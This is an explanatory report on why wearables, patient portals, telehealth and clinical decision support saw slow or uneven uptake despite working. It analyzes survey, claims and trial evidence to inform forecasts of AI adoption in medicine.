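# Health technologies that worked but were little used, and what they imply for forecasts of AI in medicine

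## The four technologies and what counts as adoption

Wearable trackers, personal health records, telehealth and clinical decision support all worked for years before most of their intended users relied on them, and some still haven't reached that level of use. Their history is relevant to forecasts of how fast artificial intelligence will change medicine, because AI tools face the same busy clinics, payment rules and habits. That history is easy to misread, because people can mean very different things when they call a technology "ready" or "adopted".

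In 1971 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues at the General Infirmary in Leeds, England, tested an early diagnostic program on 304 patients who arrived with sudden abdominal pain. A doctor took the history and examined the patient as usual, and the team entered the findings into a computer. The program used frequencies from earlier patients and Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate the probability of each of seven common causes. The cause it ranked most likely matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician to see each patient.

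In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1999), Hasman agreed that the program had performed at expert level but reported that doctors never adopted it on a large scale. Even the later desktop version needed five minutes per case, which Hasman thought far too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. Doctors may have passed over a good tool because it did not fit their working day, although tests in other hospitals have since put the quality of such tools in doubt as well.

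### What each technology does, and when it was ready

A technology is technically ready once it does its stated job reliably and someone can buy or deploy it, whether or not anyone uses it. Deciding when that happened takes judgment, and the evidence mostly gives a range of years.

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient, such as an alert about a drug interaction or a list of likely diagnoses. The clinician often has to enter the facts, and always has to read the advice and be willing to change a decision because of it. The Leeds program worked in one hospital in 1971, but a research assistant entered the data and the surgeons did not see the answers. By the mid-1980s it ran on small desktop machines that cost about £2,500. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) followed 16,737 patients at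 eight British centres and found that the first doctor's diagnosis was right in 45.6% of cases before the system arrived and 65.3% afterwards. Hardware faults made the system unavailable less than 1% of the time. If one accepts the study, the mid-1980s is a fair date for when decision support worked for the narrow task of diagnosing acute abdominal pain. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics for severe infections, did about as well as medical school faculty in a test. It never entered practice, and a doctor would have had to type in every fact about the patient.

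Telehealth is care at a distance, by video, telephone or remote monitoring. Patient and clinician must do without the examination room, and the clinic must arrange its day around calls. Norwegian hospitals have tested it since the early 1990s, and some pilots became working services (Zanaboni and Wootton, 2016, *Adoption of routine telemedicine in Norwegian hospitals*). By 2009 hospitals were paid the same for a video consultation as for an ordinary outpatient visit, so 2009 is a safe latest date for Norway. Yet Zanaboni, Knarvik and Wootton (2014), in *Adoption of routine telemedicine in Norway*, wrote only that telemedicine "appears to be ready for wider adoption."

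A personal health record is an electronic health record that the patient can see and use. Patients keep a standalone record themselves, while a tethered record belongs to a provider's system and patients reach it through a website or app called a patient portal. Patients have to register, log in and find a reason to come back, and doctors have to share their notes and answer messages. *Personal Health Record Use in the United States* (Ford, Hesse and Huerta, 2016) considers two main candidates for the starting year of its model of American uptake. The first is around 2001, when records with the minimum functions, storing health information online and communicating with a doctor, entered the market. The second is 2007, when tethered records became widely available and the American health care organization Kaiser Permanente opened its own to all members. Depending on the starting year, personal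 health records took either twelve years or six to reach the 17% of American adults who were using both functions in 2013.

Wearables are sensors that people wear, usually on the wrist, to count steps or to measure heart rate and sleep. The wearer has to keep the device charged, keep it on, and do something differently because of the readings. For the readings to affect medical care, a clinician has to look at them too. The date for wearables is the least exact of the four. By about 2010, shops were selling trackers that counted steps and sent the totals to a computer. Whether a sensor is accurate enough for medical use has to be tested and dated separately for each measurement.

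### Levels of uptake

Uptake is the share of intended users who use a technology. An uptake figure means little without a definition of the level of use being counted.

| Level | What it means | Example: video consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Someone sells the technology, or an organization has installed it | The hospital has the equipment |
| Offered | A particular user has access or an invitation | The clinic invites a patient to meet by video |
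| Tried | The user uses it at least once | The patient has one video appointment |
| Used regularly | Use becomes routine; if it continues months after the first trial, it is sustained use | The patient has most follow-ups by video for a year |
| Acted on | A clinician changes a decision because of it | The doctor adjusts a dose after the call |
| Health improved | Patients do better than they would have done without it | Fewer emergencies than among similar patients without video |

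Not every technology needs every step. Someone who sees a low step count and walks more may benefit without any clinician acting on it.

Most Norwegian hospitals tried video consultations, but they rarely used them. Zanaboni and Wootton found that 21 of 28 hospitals (75%) held a video consultation in at least one year between 2009 and 2013. Yet in 2013 Norwegian hospitals recorded only 2,879 video consultations and about 5.2 million outpatient visits, a ratio of 0.06%. One hospital in Stavanger held more than half of those consultations. The 0.06% figure understates how much of the suitable care was provided remotely, because the registry leaves out telephone calls and remote monitoring, and many outpatient visits require hands-on care or equipment. But even the hospital with the highest share, a small rehabilitation hospital, reached only 3.5%.

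Many hospitals also tried telemedicine without continuing to use it. *Exploring factors associated with the uneven utilization of telemedicine in Norway* extends the count to 2015, by which time 24 of 29 public hospitals had used telemedicine at least once but only four had used it continuously. Thirteen hospitals used it in 2009 and thirteen in 2015, but they were not all the same hospitals, so yearly totals would not show that some had stopped and others had started.

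The choice of denominator can also mislead. *Rapid progress or lengthy process?* (Ennis, Rose and colleagues, 2011) reports that 27% of Kaiser Permanente's 8.7 million patients had registered for its online record by June 2008, and that 62% of the registered patients used it at least twice in six months. Only about 17% of all patients therefore used it that often. England's National Health Service (NHS) did far worse with HealthSpace, a record it launched in 2007. The basic account held only what patients typed in themselves, while an advanced account let them see a summary of their care record and write to clinicians. The same paper reports that 0.13% of patients invited to open an advanced account did so, compared with an expected 5–10%. Registration was laborious, and people saw little point in entering data that nobody else would read.

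It also matters who uses the technology. In the British study of the abdominal pain program, Adams and colleagues reported computer advice in about three quarters of the cases where doctors could have had it. That total is made up of 44.5% in which doctors ran the program themselves and nearly 30% in which a research assistant ran it for them. A hospital without a research project would not have had that help.

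### Four things that "stalled" can mean

A "stalled" technology can mean any of several outcomes, which call for quite different forecasts. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) presents a framework for judging technology programs that separates some of these outcomes. People may never adopt a tool, or they may abandon it, and a program may fail to grow, spread to other places or last.

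Abandonment is the easiest to recognize. Greenhalgh and colleagues followed four British clinical services that tried video appointments over ordinary consumer software. By the end, a clinic for pregnant women with diabetes, whose patients usually saw several clinicians at one visit, had given up video appointments. A heart failure service, whose nurses thought a physical examination essential, had put them on hold. Services for young adults with diabetes and for cancer surgery held around 20% of follow-up appointments by video. The technology was much the same in all four, so whether video consultations count as abandoned depends on the service.

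Adoption of other technologies is slow but still rising. In the survey data that Ford and colleagues used, American use of both basic record functions rose from 5% in 2008 to 17% in 2013. An observer in 2008 could have called the personal health record a failure, but the right forecast would have been that it needed more time.

A third outcome is wide installation with little effect. A hospital can switch on alerts for every doctor and still see no change in care if the doctors dismiss most of them. The override rate is the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss without following. Even when doctors do use a tool, their patients' health may not improve. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006), an assessment for the NHS, found one randomized trial of such tools that met its standards, with 5,193 patients. Doctors with some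 form of decision aid admitted 34–39% of patients to hospital, against 43% for doctors without one. The trial found no difference in burst appendixes or unnecessary operations. Fewer admissions are a benefit, but a forecast of better surgical outcomes would have been wrong even though doctors used the tools.

Finally, people may have declined a tool because it was not worth using. Accounts of resistant doctors give this possibility too little attention, and the abdominal pain program is a good test of it. Liu and colleagues report that doctors at one hospital used the Leeds system in 64% of cases at first and in 10% later. They may have had good reason to use it less, because such tools had a smaller advantage outside the hospitals that developed them. When Liu and colleagues pooled the accuracy studies, a standard measure of how well a tool separates patients with a disease from those without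 it was about eight times higher at the hospital that had developed the tool than at an independent one. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a program for the same diagnosis on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48–59% of cases and the clinicians in 65%, and Sutton concluded that systems using Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

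It is also unclear whether the computer produced the gains in the British study. Liu and colleagues object that its eight centres followed different protocols and amounted to eight separate studies. Adams and colleagues' own figures show that a structured paper form accounted for more than half of the improvement. Doctors who only filled in the form raised their accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, and adding the computer raised it to 64.8%. Liu and colleagues estimated, on assumptions they spell out, that a paper checklist was 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than the software, so it was reasonable for a doctor to fill in the form and ignore the computer.

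Doctors can also refuse a useful tool. Hasman describes a study of emergency department residents who could consult a program on treating fractures. They were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, which were correct in fewer than 60% of cases. People that sure of themselves will not look for advice, even good advice. To judge whether a refusal was sensible, a forecaster needs evidence about the tool from somewhere other than the place that built it. This matters for AI because doctors who rightly turned down a weak tool may well accept a strong one.

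### Base rates and the outside view

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "outside view" for judging a case by how similar cases turned out. Taking the "inside view" means judging a case by its own details.

Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, illustrates the difference with an embarrassing forecast of his own. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel that was writing a high school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of good progress, the members privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and their guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven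 to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, and the book ended up taking eight more years. Fox had already known how the other teams had fared when he made his own guess, but it was as optimistic as everyone else's.

Kahneman calls the closeness of that match a fluke. He argues that the base rate gives a sensible starting point, which the forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the case. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman in New York would start from the average for women in the city, then guess higher on learning that her son is the center on his school's basketball team.

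The textbook story has a second lesson for health technology. The education ministry had lost interest by the time the book was finished, and nobody ever used it. From Fox's reference class, the team could estimate a roughly 60% chance of completing the book, but not the chance that schools would teach from it. A base rate applies to only one outcome, which in medicine means a specific level of uptake within a stated number of years. The rate at which hospitals install the software will badly mislead anyone who wants to know about patients' health.

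Choosing the reference class is harder than Kahneman's story suggests. A new AI tool that suggests diagnoses could belong with decision support, with all hospital software, or with everything people now do on a phone, and each class would give a different adoption rate. Picking cases because they famously stalled also biases the forecast toward failure.

One way to narrow the class is to ask whose routine has to change. In a behavior-bound sector, results depend on many people changing their routines, so a better tool alone changes little. A faster blood analyzer gets doctors the same report sooner, and they carry on as before. A video clinic needs patients, clinicians and booking staff all to change their routines, and it can stall if any of them don't. Much of medicine, though not all, resembles the video clinic. The label is useful to a forecaster only if they apply it before knowing the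 outcome, by listing who must change and how often, because calling a sector behavior-bound on the grounds that its tools stalled doesn't explain why they stalled.

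## What surveys and usage records show

Most evidence on uptake comes from surveys, insurance claims or software logs, and all three have gaps. Surveys can cover things people do that leave no trace in a medical system, but people misremember, and those who like a technology may be more willing to answer questions about it. An insurance claim is a bill, so it is good evidence that a visit took place, but care that the insurer won't pay for seldom produces one. Software logs record exactly what a user clicked or how many steps a tracker counted, but they contain little about the user's reasons and nothing about people who never opened the software.

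The longest data series on wearables and health records come from surveys, those on telehealth from insurance claims, and those on decision support largely from usage logs. Some of the apparent differences between these technologies therefore result from how their use was measured.

### Wearables

The best American series is the National Cancer Institute's *Health Information National Trends Survey* (HINTS). It goes to a random sample of home addresses, and one adult in each household fills it in on paper or online. *National trends in the use of wearables for health management* (Pedroso and Khera, 2026) compares the 2020, 2022 and 2024 waves, which had between 3,865 and 7,278 respondents each.

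The share of adults who had used a wearable in the past year to track their health or activity rose from 30.2% in 2020 to 41.1%, or about 108 million people, in 2024. Daily use rose only from 15.1% to 18.5%. Willingness to share the data with a clinician was high, at 81.3% in 2020 and 73.4% in 2024, but only 14.2% in 2020 and 19.2% in 2024 had shared any health data from a device in the previous year.

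Those last figures have different denominators. Willingness is a share of wearable users, while sharing is almost certainly a share of all adults. In the 2024 questionnaire, people who had not used a wearable in the past year skipped the questions about frequency and willingness, but everyone got the question about sharing. That question also covered any "electronic monitoring device or smartphone", including blood pressure monitors and glucose meters. The National Cancer Institute laid out its 2022 form the same way. The figures therefore don't show that three quarters of people want to share and fewer than a fifth do, which is roughly the conclusion the technology site Android Authority drew in *Everyone says they want to share wearable data with doctors* (2026).

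Daily use must be a share of all adults too. Android Authority reports that about half of the survey's "participants" tracked themselves daily, which can only be true of the wearable users among them, since 15.1% is half of 30.2%. With everything converted to the same base, and assuming the 2020 form had the same skip, the steps look like this:

| Share of all US adults | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
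| Used a wearable in the past year | 30.2% | 41.1% |
| Used a wearable and would share its data with a clinician | 24.6% | 30.2% |
| Used a wearable every day | 15.1% | 18.5% |
| Shared health data from any monitoring device or smartphone | 14.2% | 19.2% |

On this base, willingness rose. The percentage of users willing to share fell, probably because the newer users were less keen, but the number of users grew enough that the number of willing people still increased. The gap between willingness and sharing is also narrower on this base, with 30% willing to share and 19% having shared. The true gap is wider, because some of the 19% shared readings from a blood pressure monitor and may not own a wearable.

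Between 2020 and 2024, the share of adults using a wearable rose by 10.9 percentage points, while the share using one daily rose by 3.4, less than a third as much. "Almost every day" was a separate answer on the form, so if Pedroso and Khera counted only "every day", the 18.5% counted as daily users excludes people who skip one day a week.

Rock Health, which advises digital health companies and has an investment arm, found much heavier use in an online survey of 8,000 American adults in December 2025. According to its report, *What's your score?*, 46% owned a smart watch or smart ring, up from 13% in 2015, and 83% of the owners wore it at least five days a week. That comes to about 38% of adults, twice the HINTS figure for daily use.

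Much of the difference probably comes from the wording of the questions. Rock Health counted the days people wore the device, whereas HINTS asked how often they used it to track their health, and many people wear a smart watch mainly for messages and the time. The sample also matters. Rock Health matched its sample to the census on age, gender, region, race and income, but this does not correct for including only people who answer surveys on a computer, phone or tablet. The two sources report fairly similar rates of ownership, and Rock Health thinks growth has flattened in recent years.

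The surveys asked different questions about sharing device data. In Rock Health's sample, 59% of owners, or about 27% of adults, had at some point discussed their data with a health care provider. HealthDay's *Two-Thirds of U.S. Adults Self-Monitor Heart Health* describes an Ohio State University survey of 1,008 adults from December 2024. Nearly two thirds regularly used a device to monitor their heart health, and one in four of those, or about 16% of adults, had used the readings in a conversation with their doctor. The HINTS figure of 19.2% falls between the two, and a reasonable estimate is that a fifth of adults share device data of any kind.

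The American Medical Association's *Multi-Country Study on Consumer Wearable Data in Clinical Practice* (AMA, 2026) surveyed 2,222 physicians in six countries in early 2026. It found that 86% of American physicians look at some type of wearable data at least sometimes. This need not contradict the previous figure, because a doctor with hundreds of patients needs only a few smart watch owners among them to answer "sometimes". No more than 6% of physicians in any of the six countries had made the data part of their clinical workflow. Only 21% of physicians had patients who asked them at least weekly to review or discuss it.

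Consumer adoption of wearables was slow but did not stall. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports from the Rock Health survey that only 15% of owners got their device through a medical provider. Medical use hardly changed in the most recent two years on record. The share of adults who had shared device data was 19.0% in 2022 and 19.2% in 2024. Yet 77% of American physicians in the AMA survey saw at least some advantage for patient care.

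### How long people keep wearing a tracker

HINTS draws a new sample each time, so it can't show whether the same people keep using trackers. A steady 40% usage rate could come from the same users each year or from new people who try a tracker and then drop it.

Asking current users about their plans doesn't settle this either. Paré, Leaver and Bourget (2018), in *Diffusion of the Digital Health Self-Tracking Movement in Canada*, surveyed 4,109 adults in early 2017. They found that 24.7% owned a wearable or a smart medical device and 57.2% of those owners used theirs regularly, so regular users made up about 14% of adults. Among the regular users, 88.2% intended to continue, but that group excluded anyone who had already stopped.

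Usage logs are a better measure of continued use than surveys. *Determinants for Sustained Use of an Activity Tracker* (Hermsen, Moons and colleagues, 2017) analyzed the step records of 711 people in four French cities who received a free Fitbit Zip, a clip-on step counter, in 2013. After 100 days, 73.9% were still using it. Half had stopped by day 175.

The decline was close to a straight line, with about 2% of the original group stopping for good each week. The share of people who wore the tracker at least five days a week instead shrank by 5.7% a week after the summer holidays, halving roughly every twelve weeks. Many people therefore used the tracker occasionally for a while before they quit, and a survey question about "any use in the past year" would count them all as users.

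The figures for the end of the year are less certain. Hermsen and colleagues report in one part of their paper that 12% of people were still using the tracker after 300 days, and in another part that 16.0% were still using it after 320 days. These figures can't both be right if they measure the same thing, because the share of people who have not yet stopped can't rise. Their straight-line fit implies about 14% at day 300.

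All of these numbers are probably too low. The team collected data for 327 days but counted from each person's first day of use, and some people started wearing the tracker weeks or months into the study. Anyone who started more than four weeks in could not appear in the records at day 300. The six-month figure is much less affected, so it is safer to quote.

The same people also answered questionnaires, so this is a rare case where self-reports can be compared with logs. In January 2014, 187 of 601 respondents (31%) gave a reason for having worn the tracker on fewer than five of the past 30 days. Hermsen and colleagues estimated from the records that three quarters of participants had stopped by then. The people who quit were less likely to fill in the questionnaire, and a few may have worn trackers without ever sending the data to a phone or computer. Still, the questionnaire alone would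 have made the trackers seem far more successful than they were.

Whether the attrition counts against trackers depends on why people stopped. Of the 187 reasons, 57% were technical, including empty batteries, and 13% were lost devices. Only 9% were having no use for the tracker or lacking motivation. But the technical and motivational reasons overlap. The Zip ran on a button cell that the wearer had to replace, and a person who doesn't bother to buy a new battery can't have valued the device very highly. Newer devices are rechargeable, which removes one reason for quitting, but wearers have to charge them every day.

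The French curve does not apply directly to today's smartwatches, because the participants had answered a newspaper article and paid nothing. In Rock Health's 2025 sample, 47% of owners had used a wearable for three years or more. That figure has the opposite bias, since people who got rid of their device are no longer owners. Retention has very likely improved since 2013, but neither source shows by how much.

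### Patient portals

HINTS also has the best series on health records. The US health department's office for health information technology, ASTP/ONC, published the figures in June 2025 in *Individuals' Access and Use of Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps, 2024*. "Offered" means a provider or insurer offered the person online access to their records, and "accessed" means the person looked at them at least once in the past year. The last column, "accessed" divided by "offered", was calculated for this report.

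| Year | Offered | Offered and accessed | Accessed, among those offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 42% | 25% | 60% |
| 2020 | 59% | 38% | 64% |
| 2022 | 73% | 57% | 78% |
| 2024 | 77% | 65% | 84% |

For the first six years, uptake rose by about two percentage points a year. It then rose by 19 points in two years and by 8 in the next two. The accuracy of Ford and colleagues' 2016 forecast depends on uptake in those later years, which coincided with the pandemic and with new federal rules on patients' access to their data.

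Roughly half of the 40-point increase came from more offers and half from people being more willing to accept them. If people in 2024 had accepted offers at the 2014 rate of 60%, about 46% of adults would have looked at their records instead of 65%. Before 2020, nearly all the growth was in offers. It looked then as if about six in ten people would use a portal once they had one, and a forecaster could reasonably have taken that as an upper limit.

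Encouragement from doctors may explain part of the change. Among people offered a portal, 87% of those whose provider had encouraged them to use it did so, compared with 57% of the others. The share who reported encouragement rose from 79% in 2020 to 89% in 2024. Encouragement may not cause all of the difference in use, because patients who see doctors frequently hear more encouragement and also have more test results to look up. In line with this, 76% of people with a recent cancer diagnosis used a portal in 2024.

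These measures are generous because one login a year counts as use, which is closer to "tried" than to "used regularly" in the levels described earlier. Respondents also report how often they logged in, with a top answer of ten times or more, but the headline series leaves frequency out. The survey's response rate in 2024 was 27%, and people who return a long government questionnaire about health are probably more likely to read their test results. The statisticians weight the answers to allow for non-response, but they can adjust only for traits they can measure. The series is also not directly comparable with the 17% that Ford and colleagues took from HINTS data for 2013, because that figure counted only people who used two functions.

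The main result holds despite these reservations. The tethered record spread slowly for a decade and a half and then became normal.

Patients make far less use of apps that combine their records. In 2024, 59% of adults had more than one portal, typically with a primary care practice and then a specialist, an insurer or a laboratory. Apps such as Apple Health Records can combine the records from these portals, but only 7% of adults had ever used one, so current use must be lower. The figure was also 7% among people with several portals, who have the most to gain.

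ASTP/ONC leaves open whether people don't know about these apps or don't want them. Difficulty using phones is unlikely to be the main reason, because 57% of portal users in 2024 reached their records through an app, usually one that came with the portal. Patients must do extra work to combine their records, and they benefit only when a new doctor needs the whole history. The 7% is up from 2% in 2022, so it is too early to say that combined records have failed. But the idea is as old as the portal and has reached only about a tenth as many people.

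### Telehealth before 2020

In the decade before the pandemic, telehealth accounted for about 1% or less of American care on nearly every measure. Its use still grew a good deal during that time, and some groups of patients used it heavily.

Koma, Cubanski and Neuman (2021), in *Medicare and Telehealth*, report that 0.3% of people with outpatient cover under traditional Medicare, the government-run fee-for-service insurance for older and disabled people, used telehealth in 2016. In February 2020, telehealth made up 0.1% of primary care visits. At that time traditional Medicare paid for about 100 services by telehealth, generally only for patients in rural areas, and only if the patient traveled to a clinic or other health care facility for the session. Telehealth visits with patients in cities or at home would normally have produced no claim, so the claims can't show how many people would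 have used telehealth without these limits. The claims also leave out most ordinary telephone calls between doctors and patients, because Medicare did not pay for them as visits.

Researchers can avoid the first problem by counting only people whom the rules covered. Barnett, Huskamp and colleagues (2021) did this in *Trends in Outpatient Telemedicine Utilization Among Rural Medicare Beneficiaries, 2010 to 2019*, using the claims of every rural patient in traditional Medicare, 10.4 million people in 2019. The share with at least one telemedicine visit rose from 0.2% in 2010 to 0.9% in 2019, while the number of visits rose from 42,608 to 257,979, an average increase of 23.1% a year.

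Even among eligible people, fewer than 1 in 100 used telehealth in a given year. The share started near zero and grew by about 18% a year, based on the rounded figures. At that pace, it would have passed 10% sometime in the 2030s.

The average also combines groups that used telemedicine at very different rates. Mental health care accounted for 75.9% of the visits in 2019. People with a serious mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, made up 3% of the rural patients but had 40% of the visits. The 76% of patients with no mental health diagnosis had 15%, so people with a serious mental illness had nearly seventy times as many visits per person. In 891 counties (29% of those with enough patients to count), at least a tenth of the people with serious mental illness used telemedicine that year.

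Barnett and colleagues point out that psychiatry depends less on physical examination than other fields do, and that rural areas are especially short of mental health professionals. Telehealth had become a working service where it suited the care and where patients would often have gone without care otherwise. A forecaster who considered only telehealth in general would have missed this, and one who generalized from rural psychiatry would have greatly overestimated its use elsewhere.

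Telehealth use grew differently under private insurance. An earlier study by Barnett and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2018, used claims from a large private health plan. It found 0.02 visits per 1,000 members in 2005 and 6.57 in 2017, according to Harvard University's *Use of ‘telehealth’ rising, slowly*. Healthcare Dive reports the totals as 206 visits and about 202,300. Visits grew by 52% a year until 2014 and by 261% a year from 2015 to 2017, most likely because more insurers began to cover companies that sell video consultations directly to patients. A forecast that extended the trend to 2014 would have badly underestimated use over the next three years.

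These figures are for visits, and some patients had several. *National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023*, a later paper, gives the same figures as patients per 1,000, which overstates how many people had tried telehealth.

Counting visits can also understate how many people use a service. *Musculoskeletal Telemedicine Trends Preceding the COVID-19 Pandemic* covers 190 million outpatient visits for back pain, joint problems and similar complaints between 2014 and 2018, of which 0.02% took place by telemedicine. By 2018, telemedicine had reached 0.05% of visits but 0.27% of patients, since a patient might see a doctor many times in person and once by video. Of the nearly 33,000 people who used telemedicine, about seven in eight did so exactly once, which looks more like trying a service or using it for a single question than sustained use.

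Low availability explains some of this. In the fall of 2020, only 18% of Medicare patients with a regular doctor or clinic recalled that their provider offered telehealth before the pandemic. Where one organization ran the whole service, telehealth had been growing for years. Zanaboni and Wootton cite the US Veterans Health Administration, the public health system for former soldiers, where the number of telemedicine patients rose continuously over 20 years along an S-shaped curve. In Ontario, telemedicine consultations increased in all four regions from 2008 to 2013.

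Telehealth use in the United States grew very slowly before 2020, but it rose every year, so it hadn't stalled. *Temporal Trends and Sociodemographic Differences in Telemedicine Utilization, 2019–2024* shows that telemedicine then went from about 1% of visits to 17% by April 2020. The speed of that change suggests that neither the equipment nor people's ability to use it had been the main obstacle. Norway is a better example of a stall. Zanaboni and Wootton found that telemedicine consultations there rose only about as fast as ordinary outpatient visits between 2009 and 2013, so their share of care stayed about the same, at well under 1%.

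### Decision support

The number of hospitals that have decision support is a poor guide to how much doctors use it. Hospitals often get it as part of the software in which doctors order drugs and tests, so they may acquire alerts that no doctor asked for. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, and shows a warning if a rule is triggered. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often after choosing a reason from a list. The software records each step, so researchers can measure the override rate.

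*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review from Taipei Medical University, covered 23 studies published up to early 2019. The share of alerts that doctors overrode ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, so at the upper end they followed about one alert in 26.

A high override rate may mean that the technology failed, but it may also mean that the doctors were right and the alerts were wrong. Most of the studies therefore had pharmacists or physicians review patients' charts and judge whether overrides were appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The type of alert makes a great difference, as shown by figures from one of the reviewed studies, in which Nanji and colleagues examined outpatient prescribing in 2009–2011. The last column here is calculated from their other two.

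| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly dismissed, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergic to the drug | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate of a current drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate. They were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. The override rate alone could not show whether an alert was useless or whether doctors were ignoring a useful one.

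The judgments of appropriateness are shaky because each research team wrote its own criteria, although reviewers within a single study usually agreed closely. Two studies of intensive care units in 2016 and early 2017 both found that doctors overrode around nine in ten warnings about drug interactions. One team judged 82% of these overrides appropriate, and the other judged none appropriate. The units may have used different alerts and treated different patients, but it is hard to believe that care differed that much, so some of the gap must come from the teams' different criteria.

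A doctor can override an alert and still follow its advice. The most common reasons doctors chose for overriding included "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust the dose as recommended". For example, a doctor might prescribe the drug but order an extra blood test because of the warning. The alert log would record only the override, so someone would have to search later orders to find the test. Doctors can also click a reason because it is the quickest way past the screen, and the log would look the same as if they had meant it.

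Another possible explanation is alert fatigue: people who see many irrelevant warnings tend to start dismissing all of them, including the ones that matter. The kidney alerts in Nanji's study fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a doctor might also disagree with the rule or not know the drug well. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five reported more adverse drug events (injuries from medication) after inappropriate overrides.

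There is little sign that override rates fell over the years the review covers. A study from late 2000 found a rate of about 91%, and one from 2016–2017 found 88.5%. The studies covered different hospitals with different software, so comparing them is a poor way to measure change over time, but a large improvement should still be visible. Most of the review's studies come from teaching hospitals, which may not be typical.

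Hospitals did adopt medication alerts, but in most of the hospitals that researchers studied, doctors dismissed the majority of them. Whether that counts as a stall depends on the alerts that doctors did follow. A 90% override rate could be acceptable if dismissing an alert takes a second and the remaining 10% prevent serious errors, but not if important warnings get lost among the rest, as the kidney alerts suggest happened in some places.

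## What randomized trials show when people are given the technology

Randomized trials help determine whether people ignore a technology because it is hard to get or because it does little for them, which usage records don't show. Researchers randomly assign people to receive the technology or go without, usually provide it free with instructions, and later compare the groups. If people given the technology still don't use it, price and access can't be the main reason. If they use it and end up no healthier than the control group, they may have had little reason to want it.

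Most of these trials analyze people in the group they were originally assigned to, even if they never switched the device on. The trials therefore measure the effect of offering the technology. Insurers and hospitals need to know this effect, but it can understate the effect on people who use the technology.

### Activity trackers

*Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity* (Finkelstein, Haaland and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial called TRIPPA, which recruited 800 full-time employees, most of them with desk jobs, from 13 organizations in Singapore between June 2013 and August 2014. A control group got no tracker. The other three groups got a Fitbit Zip, the same clip-on step counter that the French volunteers wore. One of these groups got only the tracker, another could also earn money for a charity, and the third could earn the same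 amounts in cash. Participants in the two incentive groups earned S$15 (about US$11) for a week with 50,000 to 70,000 steps and S$30 for a week with more. The payments stopped after six months, and the team followed everyone for another six.

The main outcome was weekly minutes of moderate or vigorous activity lasting at least ten minutes at a time. Participants in all four groups wore a separate, sealed sensor for a week at the start, at six months and at twelve months, so the measurement did not depend on whether they were still wearing the Fitbit.

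| Group | Still wearing the Fitbit at 6 months | Extra active minutes per week against control, 6 months | Still wearing the Fitbit at 12 months | Extra active minutes per week against control, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker only | 62% (both groups combined) | 16 (may be chance) | about 10% | 37 |
| Tracker and charity payments | 62% (both groups combined) | 21 | about 10% | 32 |
| Tracker and cash | 88% | 29 | about 10% | 15 (may be chance) |

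While the payments lasted, only the cash group walked more than at the start, by 570 steps a day, and most of them kept wearing the tracker. But they earned an average of S$620 each (about US$460) for roughly four more active minutes a day than the control group. Once the payments stopped, nearly all of them stopped wearing the tracker, and their activity returned to about its starting level. At twelve months they did 23 fewer active minutes a week than people who had received the tracker alone. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that the payments undermined people's own motivation, mainly among those who were already active.

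No group had better weight, blood pressure, estimated fitness or quality of life than the control group at six or twelve months. The volunteers were 35 on average and only 9% had high blood pressure, so there was little illness to reduce. A year may also be too short for a modest change in exercise to affect health.

Oddly, the tracker-only group's advantage was largest at twelve months, when nine in ten people had stopped wearing the device. By then the control group had become less active and the tracker group had not. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that people wore the tracker for a while, learned how active they were, and no longer needed it. If so, low sustained use is a poor measure of failure for a device that people can learn from and then put away. Dropouts may also have contributed to the result, since about a fifth of the tracker-only group had left the trial by then and the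 team had to estimate their activity.

The IDEA trial tested whether a wearable tracker helps people lose weight. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Wearable Technology Combined With Lifestyle Intervention for Long-Term Weight Loss* (2016), the University of Pittsburgh enrolled 471 overweight or obese adults aged 18 to 35 between 2010 and 2012. For six months everyone followed the same program of diet, exercise and group counseling. Then everyone also got text messages, phone calls and access to a website, and one of the two groups got a tracker as well. The review *Exercise in Obesity* reports that after two years, people without the tracker had lost an average of 5.9 kg and people with it 3.5 kg.

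People given the tracker lost less weight than the others, but both groups were keeping track of their food and exercise. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Innovative Approaches for Diet, Exercise, and Activity (IDEA)*, the device group recorded them through the device's own web interface, while the others used an older method, the study website. *Guideline-Based Digital Exercise Interventions for Reducing Body Weight and Fat*, a review of digital exercise programs, reports that activity rose in both groups with no significant difference between them, so the gap in weight loss probably had more to do with eating.

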